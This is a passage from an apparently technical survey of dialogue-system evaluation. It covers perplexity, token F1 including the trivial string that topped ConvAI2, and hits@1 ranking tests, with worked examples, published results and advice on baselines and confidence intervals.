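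So the gibberish can add at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on any recorded reply, whatever the good model is like. For a ten-token reply, that is 0.069 nats per token. If the good model has a perplexity of 20, the half-useless one has a perplexity of at most 20 × exp(0.069), or about 21.4.

Teacher forcing explains how this is possible. At the first token, the combined model splits its probability between sensible openings and gibberish, so it gives the recorded opening about half the probability that the good model would. The test then supplies the recorded opening. Gibberish would hardly ever begin that way, so the combined model's later predictions are almost the same as the good model's. Nearly all of the 0.69 nats comes from the first token or two. In a live conversation, the model generates the opening itself, and half of the time it starts a gibberish reply.

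The same calculation works for any share of gibberish:

| Share of replies that are gibberish | Largest increase in loss per reply (nats) | Highest perplexity, 10-token replies | Highest perplexity, 100-token replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 21.4 | 20.1 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 25.2 | 20.5 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 31.7 | 20.9 |

The argument is stronger for images than for chat. Theis and colleagues note that models of small 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats per image, so 4.61 nats is negligible. A ten-token reply at a perplexity of 20 has a total loss of only 30 nats, and adding 4.61 nats would raise the perplexity to 31.7, which would be obvious on a leaderboard. The rise to 21.4 would not be obvious, because it is about 7% and the perplexity of some ConvAI2 entries changed by at least that much between the validation set and the hidden test set.

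This result also depends on tossing the coin only once per reply. If the model tossed a coin before every token, its loss could rise by 0.69 nats per token, and its perplexity could double to 40. Perplexity is therefore much better at detecting a model that produces wrong words throughout its replies than one that sometimes goes wrong from the start.

The derivation also holds if q produces excellent replies chosen by a person instead of gibberish. A model that uses this q 99% of the time would be a superb chatbot, and its perplexity on ten-token replies would still be at most 31.7. In principle, then, two models with perplexities between 20 and 31.7 could differ almost as much as possible in the quality of their conversation.

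Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good conversation, but the Meena results suggest that the two tend to improve together when similar models are trained in the same way. Even so, an ordinary model can give some probability to nonsensical words with little effect on its perplexity. If a model with a perplexity of 20 shifts 2% of its probability at every step to words that make no sense there, its perplexity rises to at most 20.4, but a ten-token reply sampled from it has an 18% chance of containing at least one such word. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens, as the Meena team did, removes many of these words.

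### Common words and rare errors

Perplexity gives every token of the recorded reply the same weight, and many tokens in casual conversation are short grammatical words or punctuation. In the hunter's line from PersonaChat, "i also remodel homes when i am not out bow hunting .", only four of the 12 tokens carry the subject matter: "remodel", "homes", "bow" and "hunting". (This counts each word and the full stop as one token.)

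If a new version of a model reduces its loss by 0.3 nats on each of the other eight tokens, it saves 2.4 nats in total. It could then give "hunting" a probability 11 times lower than before and still have the same perplexity on this line. A reader would probably care more about how well the model predicts the character's hobby than about its slightly better guesses for "when" and "am". Content words are usually harder to predict, so each one tends to add more to the loss than a grammatical word, but there are fewer of them. Serban and colleagues mention a partial remedy in their survey, a variant of perplexity that skips very common words.

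Serious errors may barely affect perplexity if they are rare. By the same reasoning as in the gibberish example, a chatbot that insults the user in one reply out of a hundred, but is otherwise identical to a polite one, has a loss at most 0.01 nats per reply higher. On ten-token replies, that raises a perplexity of 20 to at most 20.02. Yet a user who receives seven replies has about a 7% chance of being insulted. Perplexity is computed on recorded human replies, so the chatbot's insults affect it only by slightly lowering the probability the model assigns to those replies.

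Averaging can hide an error even when the test includes the item the model gets wrong. Veličković and colleagues studied models that copy strings of 0s and 1s. They proved that, for a wide class of Transformers, if a model can copy some endlessly growing string with complete certainty, it must copy other strings wrongly while its log perplexity on them approaches zero. A string the model copies correctly and one it copies wrongly can differ in a single digit. As the strings get longer, that digit influences the model's output less and less, so the model gets it wrong. Its loss on the digit may be large, but the average divides that loss by the length of the whole string.

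They observed the same trend, with more noise, in Google's language model Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. Chat replies are much too short for the proof to apply directly, but pooling the tokens of a whole test set has a similar effect. In a test with 80,000 tokens, one extra loss of 10 nats raises a perplexity of 20 by less than 0.003.

### The 2026 dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

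In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about perplexity as a measure of general capability. Their dispute concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, rather than dialogue. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed for OpenAI that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on unseen material from the company's codebase. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards. Kaplan's example, given in a Chinese news report,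 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability measure, against 149 for o3.

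## Computing token F1 and testing it with trivial replies

To measure token F1, researchers have a model write one reply to each context and count the words the reply shares with the recorded one. The "tokens" are ordinary words, not the pieces of words in a model's vocabulary.

### Counting the shared words

ParlAI's scoring code, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, begins by normalising the text. The whole procedure is:

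1. Put both replies in lower case, remove the punctuation, and drop "a", "an" and "the".
2. Split each reply into words at the spaces.
3. Count the shared words. If the model writes "do" three times and the recorded reply has it once, that is one match.
4. Divide the matches by the number of words in the model's reply to get precision, and by the number of words in the recorded reply to get recall.
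5. Take the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or zero if there are no matches.
6. Average the results over all test items.

The harmonic mean simplifies to a short formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × matches / (words in the model's reply + words in the recorded reply)

Papers often multiply the average by 100, so an F1 of 19.5 means 0.195.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a movie. The recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model might reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" That reply is sensible, but it shares no words with the recorded one, so its F1 is 0.

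Suppose the model replies "i am you to do and your is like". This is gibberish, but it shares "i" and "do" with the recorded reply. Both replies have nine words, so precision and recall are both 2/9, and the F1 is 0.22.

Small differences in the code change these numbers. A similar script on Hugging Face deletes punctuation, which turns "let's" into "lets" and gives the recorded reply the nine words counted above. ParlAI's code replaces punctuation with a space, so "let's" becomes "let" and "s", the recorded reply has ten words, and the F1 falls to 0.21. In the ConvAI2 paper, Dinan and colleagues describe precision as the fraction of the model's words that the recorded reply contains, without mentioning repeats. Taken literally, this would give the reply "i i i i" a precision of 1, whereas the procedure above gives it 0.25.

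Precision or recall alone would be easy to exploit. The one-word reply "i" has a precision of 1 against the recorded reply about the movie, and a reply that listed every word in the dictionary would have a recall close to 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays near the lower number. The reply "i" therefore gets an F1 of 0.20, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall is 0.56.

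### A score for any system, and one that responds to decoding

More ConvAI2 entrants have a leaderboard score for F1 (17 of 23) than for perplexity (12) or hits@1 (12), because F1 requires only a written reply from the model.

F1, unlike perplexity, also depends on the decoding procedure. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, tested this with BART, a generative model, on Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations in which one speaker can look things up. BART's F1 was 20.9 with beam search and 17.1 with sampling from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Narrowing the sampling to the top 30%, which leaves little room for anything except the most likely token, raised the score to 20.6. The team used F1 to choose settings such as the beam size.

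It is less clear whether F1 picks the right decoding settings. The Meena team found that beam search gave duller answers than sampling. But in *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had people rate replies that one network produced with four decoding procedures. The network was trained on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations about interesting facts. Replies made by always taking the most likely token averaged 2.76 out of 5, while those from three kinds of sampling averaged between 2.29 and 2.40. Mehri and Eskenazi had not tuned the sampling, so they warn against concluding that it is worse in general. A higher F1 for cautious decoding may therefore agree with people's ratings in one experiment and disagree in another.

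### The nine-word string that beat every entrant

During the ConvAI2 competition, Dinan and colleagues built the gibberish reply from frequent words in the training set and scored a program that sent it in response to every message.

| | F1, hidden test set | F1, validation set |
|---|---|---|
| "i am you to do and your is like" | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| Hugging Face, the best entrant | 19.5 | 19.1 |

The difference of 0.1 on the test set is negligible, but the string leads by 1.4 points on the validation set. Ten of the 17 entrants were much further behind, scoring between 15 and 17.

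The string needs only two matching words to get an F1 of 0.20 against a recorded reply of 11 words. The two replies quoted earlier from the hunter's conversation are typical. The string shares "you" and "is" with "you must be very fast . hunting is one of my favorite hobbies .", for an F1 of 0.19. It shares "i" and "am" with "i also remodel homes when i am not out bow hunting .", for an F1 of 0.20. If a model answered the partner's remark about canning with "that sounds fun, do you sell your jam?", it would score 0 against the second reply.

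Adding a word to the model's reply increases the denominator of F1 by 1 and, if the word matches, the numerator by 2. For a recorded reply of a given length, the expected F1 therefore rises if the word's chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.20, the threshold is 10%. Grammatical words like "to" and "you" can easily exceed it in first-meeting small talk because they appear whatever the subject. The next reply could be about almost anything (the one-to-many problem), so adding most content words lowers the expected F1. Even when the persona mentions a bow, "archery" probably has less than a 10% chance of matching.

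This fault can appear in any dataset because F1, unlike perplexity, does not reward a model for matching the whole distribution of human replies. A model gets the highest expected F1 by always giving the reply that overlaps most, on average, with human replies, even if nobody would ever say it. A model that perfectly imitated the variety of human replies would usually score lower.

Mehri and Eskenazi repeated the test on Topical-Chat with a string of the ten most common tokens, ". i the , that a to it is of". It got an F1 of 25.6, 3.6 points above a Transformer trained by the dataset's creators. Two of those tokens are punctuation marks and two are articles, so their code evidently kept the punctuation and articles that ParlAI removes. The meaningless string scored highest on both datasets, though its 25.6 on Topical-Chat is not comparable with the 19.6 on ConvAI2.

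### Comparing word overlap with human ratings

A trivial reply with a high score proves that F1 can be exploited, but not that it is unreliable for ordinary models, which have not been built to exploit it. To test its reliability on their replies, researchers need to compare overlap scores with people's opinions of the same replies.

In the best-known comparison, Liu and colleagues took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, in which people help each other with technical problems. For each context they collected five replies: one drawn at random from elsewhere in the test set, two chosen by different retrieval models, one written by a generative model, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with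 the rest.

They then calculated how well several automatic measures agreed with the ratings. BLEU-2 counts matching runs of up to two words, and BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four. METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and ROUGE counts words that appear in the same order. The embedding average compares lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when a measure ranks the replies in the same order as the raters and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

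| Compared with the human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The correlations on Twitter are weak, and none on Ubuntu differs statistically from zero. The raters agreed closely, so vague or arbitrary ratings can't explain this. Liu and colleagues suggest that good Ubuntu replies depend on specific technical terms, which the models seldom produced. The BLEU-4 correlation on Twitter is also odd, because only four replies scored above a billionth. It came from a small constant that the software adds to avoid zeros, which let shorter matches have a slight effect.

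Differences in length lowered the automatic scores but had no clear effect on the human ratings. The researchers split the Twitter replies into two groups by how much their word counts differed from the recorded reply's, with the cutoff at six words. The replies closer in length had an average BLEU-1 (the single-word version) of 0.17, against 0.10 for the others. The average human ratings were 2.66 and 2.57, a difference well within chance. Token F1 can have the same problem because its denominator includes both word counts. A five-word reply with three matches against a nine-word recorded reply has an F1 of 0.43. If the model adds a friendly second sentence of ten words, none of which match, the F1 falls to 0.25.

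With only 20 contexts per dataset, the exact correlations are uncertain. BLEU was also designed to compare systems over a whole test set, so it might rank models correctly even if it is unreliable on single replies. Two papers tested this. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017) found even lower correlations for single replies, and word overlap also failed to rank four sources of replies (two retrieval models, a generative model and people) in the same order as the raters. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) found no strong positive correlation between any word-overlap measure and its human ratings, even though two separate rounds of collecting those ratings correlated at 0.97.

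Liu and colleagues did not test token F1 or perplexity. They excluded perplexity because it isn't computed reply by reply and doesn't apply to retrieval models, and they excluded ranking measures because these don't compare a proposed reply with the recorded one. Later papers have still used the study in arguments that cover perplexity. *USR*, for instance, cites it in the introduction as evidence that standard metrics fail, and soon afterwards lists perplexity among the "poorly-correlated" ones. The study is fair evidence against metrics closely related to F1, but it provides no evidence about perplexity.

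*USR* provides better evidence about F1 itself. Six dialogue researchers rated replies to 60 contexts from each of two datasets, with three ratings per reply. The rank correlation between F1 and overall quality was 0.16 on Topical-Chat and 0.14 on PersonaChat. METEOR's correlations were higher, at 0.34 and 0.25. The raters also preferred newly written human replies to the recorded ones, by 4.80 to 4.36 on PersonaChat, even though only the recorded reply can get a perfect F1. Mehri and Eskenazi think this may be because the new replies were written with the ratings in mind, while the original speakers cared more about the whole conversation.

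### Dropping the common words

The trivial string scores well because of its common words, so an obvious fix is to ignore them. Shuster and colleagues define Rare F1, which counts only the less frequent words that together account for half of all the words people used in the dataset. *Hindsight* (2021), a paper on models that look up passages before replying, uses Novel-F1, which leaves out both common words and any word already in the context.

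The reason was an experiment on Wizard of Wikipedia in which the researchers replaced the passage the person had relied on with other passages. The models still scored an F1 of about 15, roughly 80% of the best models' 19. The 15 fell to 8 when the researchers ignored common words, and to 4 when they also ignored words from the context. Much of the original score therefore didn't depend on finding the right information.

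On Wizard of Wikipedia, 121 words account for half of all the words people write. All nine words of the ConvAI2 string are on that list, so its Novel-F1 would be zero. But the list also includes "music", "food" and every word of "how are you". A recorded reply made up entirely of listed words has nothing left to match. The right cut-off also varies between datasets. For a set of questions and answers, a cut-off of half removed numbers and rarer words that could have been part of the answer, so the researchers lowered it to a third, which shortened the list to 55 words.

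Ignoring common words doesn't necessarily bring the score closer to people's opinions. When Liu and colleagues removed common words and punctuation from their Twitter replies, BLEU-2's rank correlation with the ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-1, the nearest of their measures to token F1, hardly changed, going from 0.17 to 0.16. In the study by Shuster and colleagues, rare F1 had a correlation of 0.87 with how often raters found a model's replies knowledgeable, compared with 0.61 for ordinary F1. For engagingness, the correlation was −0.40 for rare F1 and 0.10 for ordinary F1. With only nine models, a correlation must be beyond about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. Rare F1 is therefore a reasonable way to check for informative content, but there is no good evidence that it measures whether people enjoy a conversation.

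### Collecting more recorded replies

Another fix is to give each context several recorded replies, score the model's reply against each, and keep the highest F1. If someone had also answered the movie suggestion with "Sure, which film is out?", the reply about Turing would share four words with that answer and rise from an F1 of 0 to 0.62.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with the extra DailyDialog replies they had collected. They had people judge five replies to each of 100 contexts, then scored those replies against either the original recorded reply alone or all five reference replies. Every measure they tried agreed better with the human judgements when it used all five references.

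Adding references addresses the one-to-many problem directly, but only partly. Gupta and colleagues had to collect nearly 27,000 extra replies, and five per context is still a small sample of what people might say. Liu and colleagues doubted that anyone could collect enough for word overlap to work well. More references also give a trivial string more chances to match, so its score will rise too. A model's F1 against five references therefore has to be compared with the trivial string's F1 against the same five.

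### Comparing a reply with a knowledge text

The Wizard of Wikipedia dataset records which Wikipedia sentence a person used when writing a reply. Shuster and colleagues define Knowledge F1 as the overlap between the model's reply and that sentence. It is narrower than ordinary F1 because it measures only whether the model used the relevant information.

Knowledge F1 was clearly useful for one of their models, because F1 alone would have favored the version that made false statements more often. The model could read either 5 or 25 retrieved documents before replying. On unfamiliar topics, moving from 5 to 25 raised its F1 from 22.0 to 22.7 but lowered its Knowledge F1 from 25.5 to 22.3. Raters found false statements in 7.9% of its replies with 5 documents and 19.8% with 25.

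A trivial reply that copies the correct sentence from Wikipedia scores a perfect 100 on Knowledge F1. It also scores 35.9 on ordinary F1, far above the 22.5 of a model that had to find the information itself. The people in the dataset score only 35.9 on Knowledge F1, because they mix the facts with small talk. (The two figures are equal because F1 is the same whichever text counts as the reply.) When the researchers gave a model the correct sentence, its Knowledge F1 was 61.2. Above 35.9, a higher Knowledge F1 may therefore just mean that the model's replies sound more like an encyclopedia than people's replies do.

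The ratings are consistent with this. Across the nine models, Knowledge F1 had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of how knowledgeable the replies were and −0.66 with ratings of how engaging they were. Both correlations may largely be due to one model. The only model that looked nothing up was by far the least knowledgeable and also the most engaging, and one extreme point can produce a strong correlation in a group of nine. Most PersonaChat replies have no knowledge text. A researcher could measure overlap with the persona instead, but would have to watch for the same copying.

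### Overlap scores in current persona research

Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, note that many recent papers on personalised dialogue still report BLEU, ROUGE and F1 as their main results. They illustrate the problem with these overlap scores using the recorded reply "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year." If a model changes "Yes" to "No", eight of the nine words still match, and the F1 is 0.89.

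Zhang and Traum's main case is LAPDOG, a 2023 system that adds short stories to a character's persona. Its developers used overlap scores to train and test it. Zhang and Traum found that the code had removed some turns from the conversations and given others to the wrong speaker. In one training example, a speaker says "A little bit. I can get into Taylor Swift", but the question about country music that prompted it is missing. Overlap with the recorded reply can't reveal such a fault because the comparison doesn't include the context.

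They retrained LAPDOG and a version without the stories on complete ConvAI2 conversations. LAPDOG had the higher F1, 18.06 against 17.23, but scored lower on BLEU and ROUGE. Two people rated the replies in 20 conversations and gave LAPDOG an average of 2.45 out of 5, the version without the stories 2.83, and the original human replies 3.85. The raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.44 on average, but with F1 at only 0.09 and 0.19. The study is small, one of the raters was Traum, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant. The results don't support the claim that the stories made conversations worse, or that a higher F1 made them better.

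Both F1 scores are below the 19.6 and 20.5 that the nine-word string got in ConvAI2. The test items and the scoring code may differ, so this isn't a strict comparison. The string's score on the same items would still help readers interpret the results.

### Reporting a constant reply

Anyone who publishes an F1 score can also compute the score of a fixed reply in a few minutes, because ParlAI includes a model that always returns the same reply. Roller demonstrates this model on 8,069 DailyDialog items in *Understanding and adding metrics*, which also gives results for the 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot.

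| | F1 | BLEU-4 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "how may i help you ?" | 11.63 | 0.26 | 1 |
| BlenderBot 90M | 13.45 | 0.21 | 0 |

BlenderBot's F1 score of 13.45 is hard to interpret without a baseline. The model scored less than two points higher than the constant reply, which ignores the conversation, and it scored lower on BLEU-4. Roller chose the constant sentence only to show how the software works, so a string designed to score well would probably narrow the F1 gap or reverse it.

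A stronger baseline is a fixed string that starts with the most frequent words in the training replies. Each step adds the word that raises the average F1 on the training set the most, until no word raises it. The string should then be scored on the same test items as the model, with the same normalisation and number of recorded replies, and the two results printed side by side. The words must come from the training set, because choosing them on the test set would give the baseline an unfair advantage. If the test includes a knowledge text or a persona, the table should also have a row for a program that copies it.

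## Building a ranking test and computing hits@1

In a ranking test, a model chooses a reply from a short list instead of writing one, so the wording of its own replies doesn't matter.

### The procedure

In the version used for PersonaChat and ConvAI2, the steps are:

1. Take a context and its recorded reply.
2. Draw 19 replies at random from other conversations. These are the distractors.
3. Add the recorded reply and shuffle the 20 candidates.
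4. Have the model score every candidate, given the context.
5. Count the item as correct if the recorded reply has the highest score.
6. Divide the number of correct items by the number of items.

The resulting score is hits@1/20, on which random guessing averages 5%, as does any other method that ignores the context. The distractors are ordinary replies from the same dataset, so a model can't pick out the recorded reply without using the conversation. Hits@1 therefore has no equivalent of the nine-word string that beat every ConvAI2 entrant on token F1.

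Shuffling the candidates guards against a programming error. In Hugging Face's copy of PersonaChat, for example, the recorded reply is always last. If the candidates stay in that order and a faulty model gives all 20 the same score, a program that picks the first of the tied candidates will report a hits@1 of 0%, and one that picks the last will report 100%.

### From Ubuntu support logs to PersonaChat

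PersonaChat's ranking test comes from research on technical support. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, extracted almost a million two-person conversations from chat rooms where people help each other with Ubuntu, a free operating system. They paired each test context with its actual next message and either one or nine random messages from elsewhere in the test set.

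They didn't ask models to write replies because they doubted that the models of the time could do it well and knew of no suitable automatic measure for the results. They hypothesized that progress in choosing replies would eventually lead to progress in writing them.

Their metric was Recall@k, the share of items on which the recorded reply is among the model's top k candidates. In web search, recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. Here each item has only one right answer, so its recall is either 0 or 1, and the average over items is the share of successes. Recall@1 is the same as hits@1.

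The table compares TF-IDF, a word-matching formula that gives rare words more weight, with two recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time. One of these networks, the LSTM, is better at retaining information over long texts.

| | Chance | TF-IDF | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@1, 2 candidates | 50% | 65.9% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Recall@1, 10 candidates | 10% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 60.4% |
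| Recall@2, 10 candidates | 20% | 54.5% | 54.7% | 74.5% |
| Recall@5, 10 candidates | 50% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 92.6% |

Word matching and the simple network are level on Recall@1 with ten candidates, but the network is 11 points ahead on Recall@5 and also when there are only two candidates. The gap between them depends on k and the number of candidates.

Zhang and colleagues adopted the test for PersonaChat, with 19 distractors, and called the metric hits@1. They used N for the number of distractors, so N was 19. In the ConvAI2 paper, Dinan and colleagues define hits@1/N as a choice between the recorded reply and N−1 distractors, but then give N as 19. Taken literally, that would mean 18 distractors. The metric's name in the same paper is hits@1/20, so N should be 20, and the 19 is probably left over from the older notation. (The Ubuntu paper has a similar slip, with ten wrong replies in one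 place and nine in another.)

### How retrieval models score a candidate

The Ubuntu networks are dual encoders. A dual encoder turns the context into a list of numbers, c, and the candidate into another list, r, without comparing the two texts while it reads them. It then estimates the probability that the candidate is the real next message:

p = σ(cᵀMr + b)

M is a grid of learned weights, one for each pairing of a number in c with a number in r. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Neither σ nor the constant b changes the order of the candidates, so the ranking depends only on cᵀMr.

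*Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler version without M, called a bi-encoder. Its score is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. If the context is (2, 1), the reply (3, 0) scores 6 and the reply (1, 2) scores 4. Real lists have hundreds of numbers.

They compared it with two other designs. A cross-encoder reads the context and the candidate together as one text, so it can relate any word in the context to any word in the candidate. A poly-encoder is a compromise that turns the candidate into one list of numbers but the context into several. The candidate's numbers determine how much weight each of the context's lists gets, and the final score is again a dot product.

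| Design | Hits@1/20, ConvAI2 hidden test set | Time to score 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 84.8% | 0.02 seconds |
| Poly-encoder with 360 context lists | 86.8% | 0.09 seconds |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | 266 seconds (estimated) |

The times are for a graphics processor. The bi-encoder and poly-encoder are fast because they can encode the candidates in advance, whereas the cross-encoder has to process every candidate again for each context. The difference hardly matters with 20 candidates, but Humeau and colleagues note that a working retrieval chatbot would choose from the whole training set of more than 100,000 replies. The cross-encoder has the best score on the test, but it would take over four minutes to choose each reply.

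### TransferTransfo's ranking head

TransferTransfo, which won the automatic round of ConvAI2, ranks candidates using the second of its two outputs, called a ranking head, rather than by how likely it would be to generate them.

To score a candidate, the network takes the persona, the recent turns and the candidate as one sequence with a special marker at the end. The head, a single linear layer, turns the network's internal state at that marker into a score. In training, Wolf and colleagues gave the network the recorded reply and two to six random distractors, converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and adjusted the network to raise the probability of the recorded reply. They trained it on next-token prediction at the same time.

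TransferTransfo's hits@1 was 80.7% on the hidden test set. That figure comes from the ranking head, while its perplexity of 16.28 comes from the next-token output, so the good hits@1 doesn't show that the token probabilities are good at ranking. The head also influenced the chatbot's written replies, because the program chose among beam search's candidate replies using a mix of their probability per token and the head's score. Giving the head's score more weight made replies stick more closely to the persona but less varied.

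### Ranking by a generative model's probabilities

Researchers can also compute hits@1 for a generative model without a ranking head. They add up the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens, as they would for perplexity, and rank the candidates by the total.

Generative models rank candidate replies poorly. In the PersonaChat experiments, their hits@1 was between 8.2% and 12.5%, not far above chance, while most of the retrieval models scored between 32% and 51%. The pattern was similar in ConvAI2, where four entrants besides Hugging Face have both a perplexity and a hits@1 on the leaderboard. Their hits@1 was between 10.9% and 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' word probabilities may be good enough for predicting words but not calibrated well enough to compare whole sentences.

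Length is another likely reason. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so short replies have an advantage. Suppose the candidate "ok" has a total of −3 and the ten-token recorded reply has −20. "Ok" then ranks above the recorded reply because the model assigns it about 24 million times the probability.

Dividing each total by the number of tokens reverses the result, because "ok" stays at −3 and the recorded reply rises to −2. But averaging favours long stock phrases, in which each word makes the next one easy to predict. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the partner has just mentioned hunting.

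| Candidate | Total log-probability | Average per token | Total without the context | Total with context minus total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ok" | −3 | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| "hi , how are you doing today ?" | −12 | −1.5 | −11 | −1 |
| "i love hunting too , my uncle taught me ." (recorded) | −20 | −2.0 | −30 | 10 |

The total ranks "ok" first, the average ranks the greeting first, and only the last column ranks the recorded reply first. The last column measures how much more probable the context makes a reply, so a phrase doesn't score higher just for being common everywhere. The sentence about the uncle is rare in general, but the mention of hunting makes it about 22,000 times more probable.

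This correction is also the best possible rule for a test with random distractors. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a person gives reply y to context x, and p(y) the share of y among all replies in the dataset. The recorded reply is a draw from p(y | x), and the 19 distractors are draws from p(y). If candidate i is the recorded reply, the probability of getting this particular set of 20 is

p(yᵢ | x) × the product of p(yⱼ) over the other 19 candidates

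The product of p(y) over all 20 candidates is the same whichever one is the recorded reply, and dividing by it leaves p(yᵢ | x) / p(yᵢ). The candidate with the highest ratio is therefore the most likely to be the recorded reply. The logarithm of this ratio is log p(yᵢ | x) − log p(yᵢ), the quantity in the last column.

Even a model with perfectly accurate probabilities would therefore lose points if it ranked replies by p(y | x) alone. The low scores in the PersonaChat experiments may be due partly to this scoring rule and not only to poor calibration.

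The easiest way to estimate p(y) is to run the model with an empty context, but the model may treat that as the start of a conversation and give greetings too high a probability. Averaging the reply's probability over many contexts from other conversations would be more accurate but much slower.

A model's hits@1 thus depends on its scoring rule as well as on what it has learned about conversation. The same network could get three different scores under the three rules in the table, so a hits@1 for a generative model means little unless the paper states which rule it used.

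### The number of candidates

The test gets harder as the number of candidates grows, because the recorded reply has to outscore all the others. If each distractor independently has a 2% chance of outscoring the recorded reply, the probability that the recorded reply comes first is 68% with 20 candidates (0.98^19) and 14% with 100 (0.98^99).

But real items differ in difficulty. A recorded reply about bow hunting may outrank almost any random sentence, while "that's cool" may rank below many of them. The last column of the table assumes that distractors never outrank the recorded reply on half of the items and that each has a 4% chance of doing so on the other half, so the average is still 2%.

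| Candidates | Every item equally hard | Half the items easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98% |
| 20 | 68% | 73% |
| 100 | 14% | 51% |

The Ubuntu results fit uneven item difficulty better than equal difficulty. The LSTM chose the correct reply 87.8% of the time against one distractor. If all items were equally hard, it would get 31% against nine distractors, but it got 60.4%. Converting a score to a different number of candidates therefore requires knowing how difficulty varies between items.

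The kind of conversation can affect hits@1 more than the number of candidates does. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* reports that its larger poly-encoder got 93.2% with 100 candidates on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 90.0% with 20 candidates on ConvAI2. Each Wizard of Wikipedia conversation has a set topic, which probably makes most random replies easy to rule out.

The chance score also depends on the design of the test. *Viola* (2021), a paper on a chatbot that generates several replies and picks one, reports results for ConvAI2 and a custom dataset. Random guessing gets 5% on ConvAI2 but 54.9% on the custom data, where there are usually fewer than 20 candidates and often more than one good reply. The best ranking model got 69.5% on the custom data, a modest result given how high chance is there, though it would be excellent if chance were 5%.

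### Sampling error

Hugging Face's 80.7% is based on 6,634 test items, and another set of items would have given a slightly different figure. For a proportion p measured on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is 0.48 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 79.8% to 81.6%.

The true margin of error is probably wider, because items from the same conversation are not independent. For example, if the person who wrote the recorded replies tends to be vague, the model may get several items wrong for the same reason.

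If each conversation provides m items and the correlation between their results is ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The hidden test set has 1,015 conversations, so m is about 6.5. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error from 0.48 to 0.60 points. It would reach 1.24 points if, in each conversation, the model got every item right or every item wrong.

Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole conversations. They draw 1,015 conversations at random, allowing repeats, and compute hits@1 on the items in that sample. They repeat this many times to see how much the score varies. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models make decisions that fit a character, takes this approach. Several of its 673 multiple-choice questions share a scenario, so it computes confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios instead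 of single questions.

### People taking the test

In *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016) tested how well people answer ranking questions. The participants were 145 crowdworkers and eight "lab experts", who were volunteers from a university computer science department. Each question had five candidate replies, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The conversations came from film subtitles, Twitter and the Ubuntu logs. The researchers also tested the dual encoder from the Ubuntu paper.

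| Recall@1, 5 candidates | Crowdworkers | Lab experts | Dual encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 65.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Twitter | 74.1% | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| Ubuntu | 52.9% | 83.8% | 66.2% |

The crowdworker figure for Ubuntu covers the 135 workers who reported little or no knowledge of the system. The other ten reported more experience but did no better, scoring 52.0%.

Lowe and colleagues describe the model as similar to the crowdworkers and worse than the lab experts. The similarity holds only on average, since the model was 15 points behind the crowdworkers on films and 13 points ahead on Ubuntu. The lab experts' scores also have margins of error of 7 to 10 points, which assume that all answers are independent. Some of the experts' lead may come from taking more care rather than from knowing Ubuntu, since they spent about 50% longer on the survey and also did better on Twitter, where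 technical knowledge should matter much less.

The lab experts had the most trouble with films. The researchers point out that film lines are often short and generic, and a transcript leaves out the pictures and the story. In one question, the whole context is "yo" followed by "damone . it 's mark", and the options include "what happened to your date ?"

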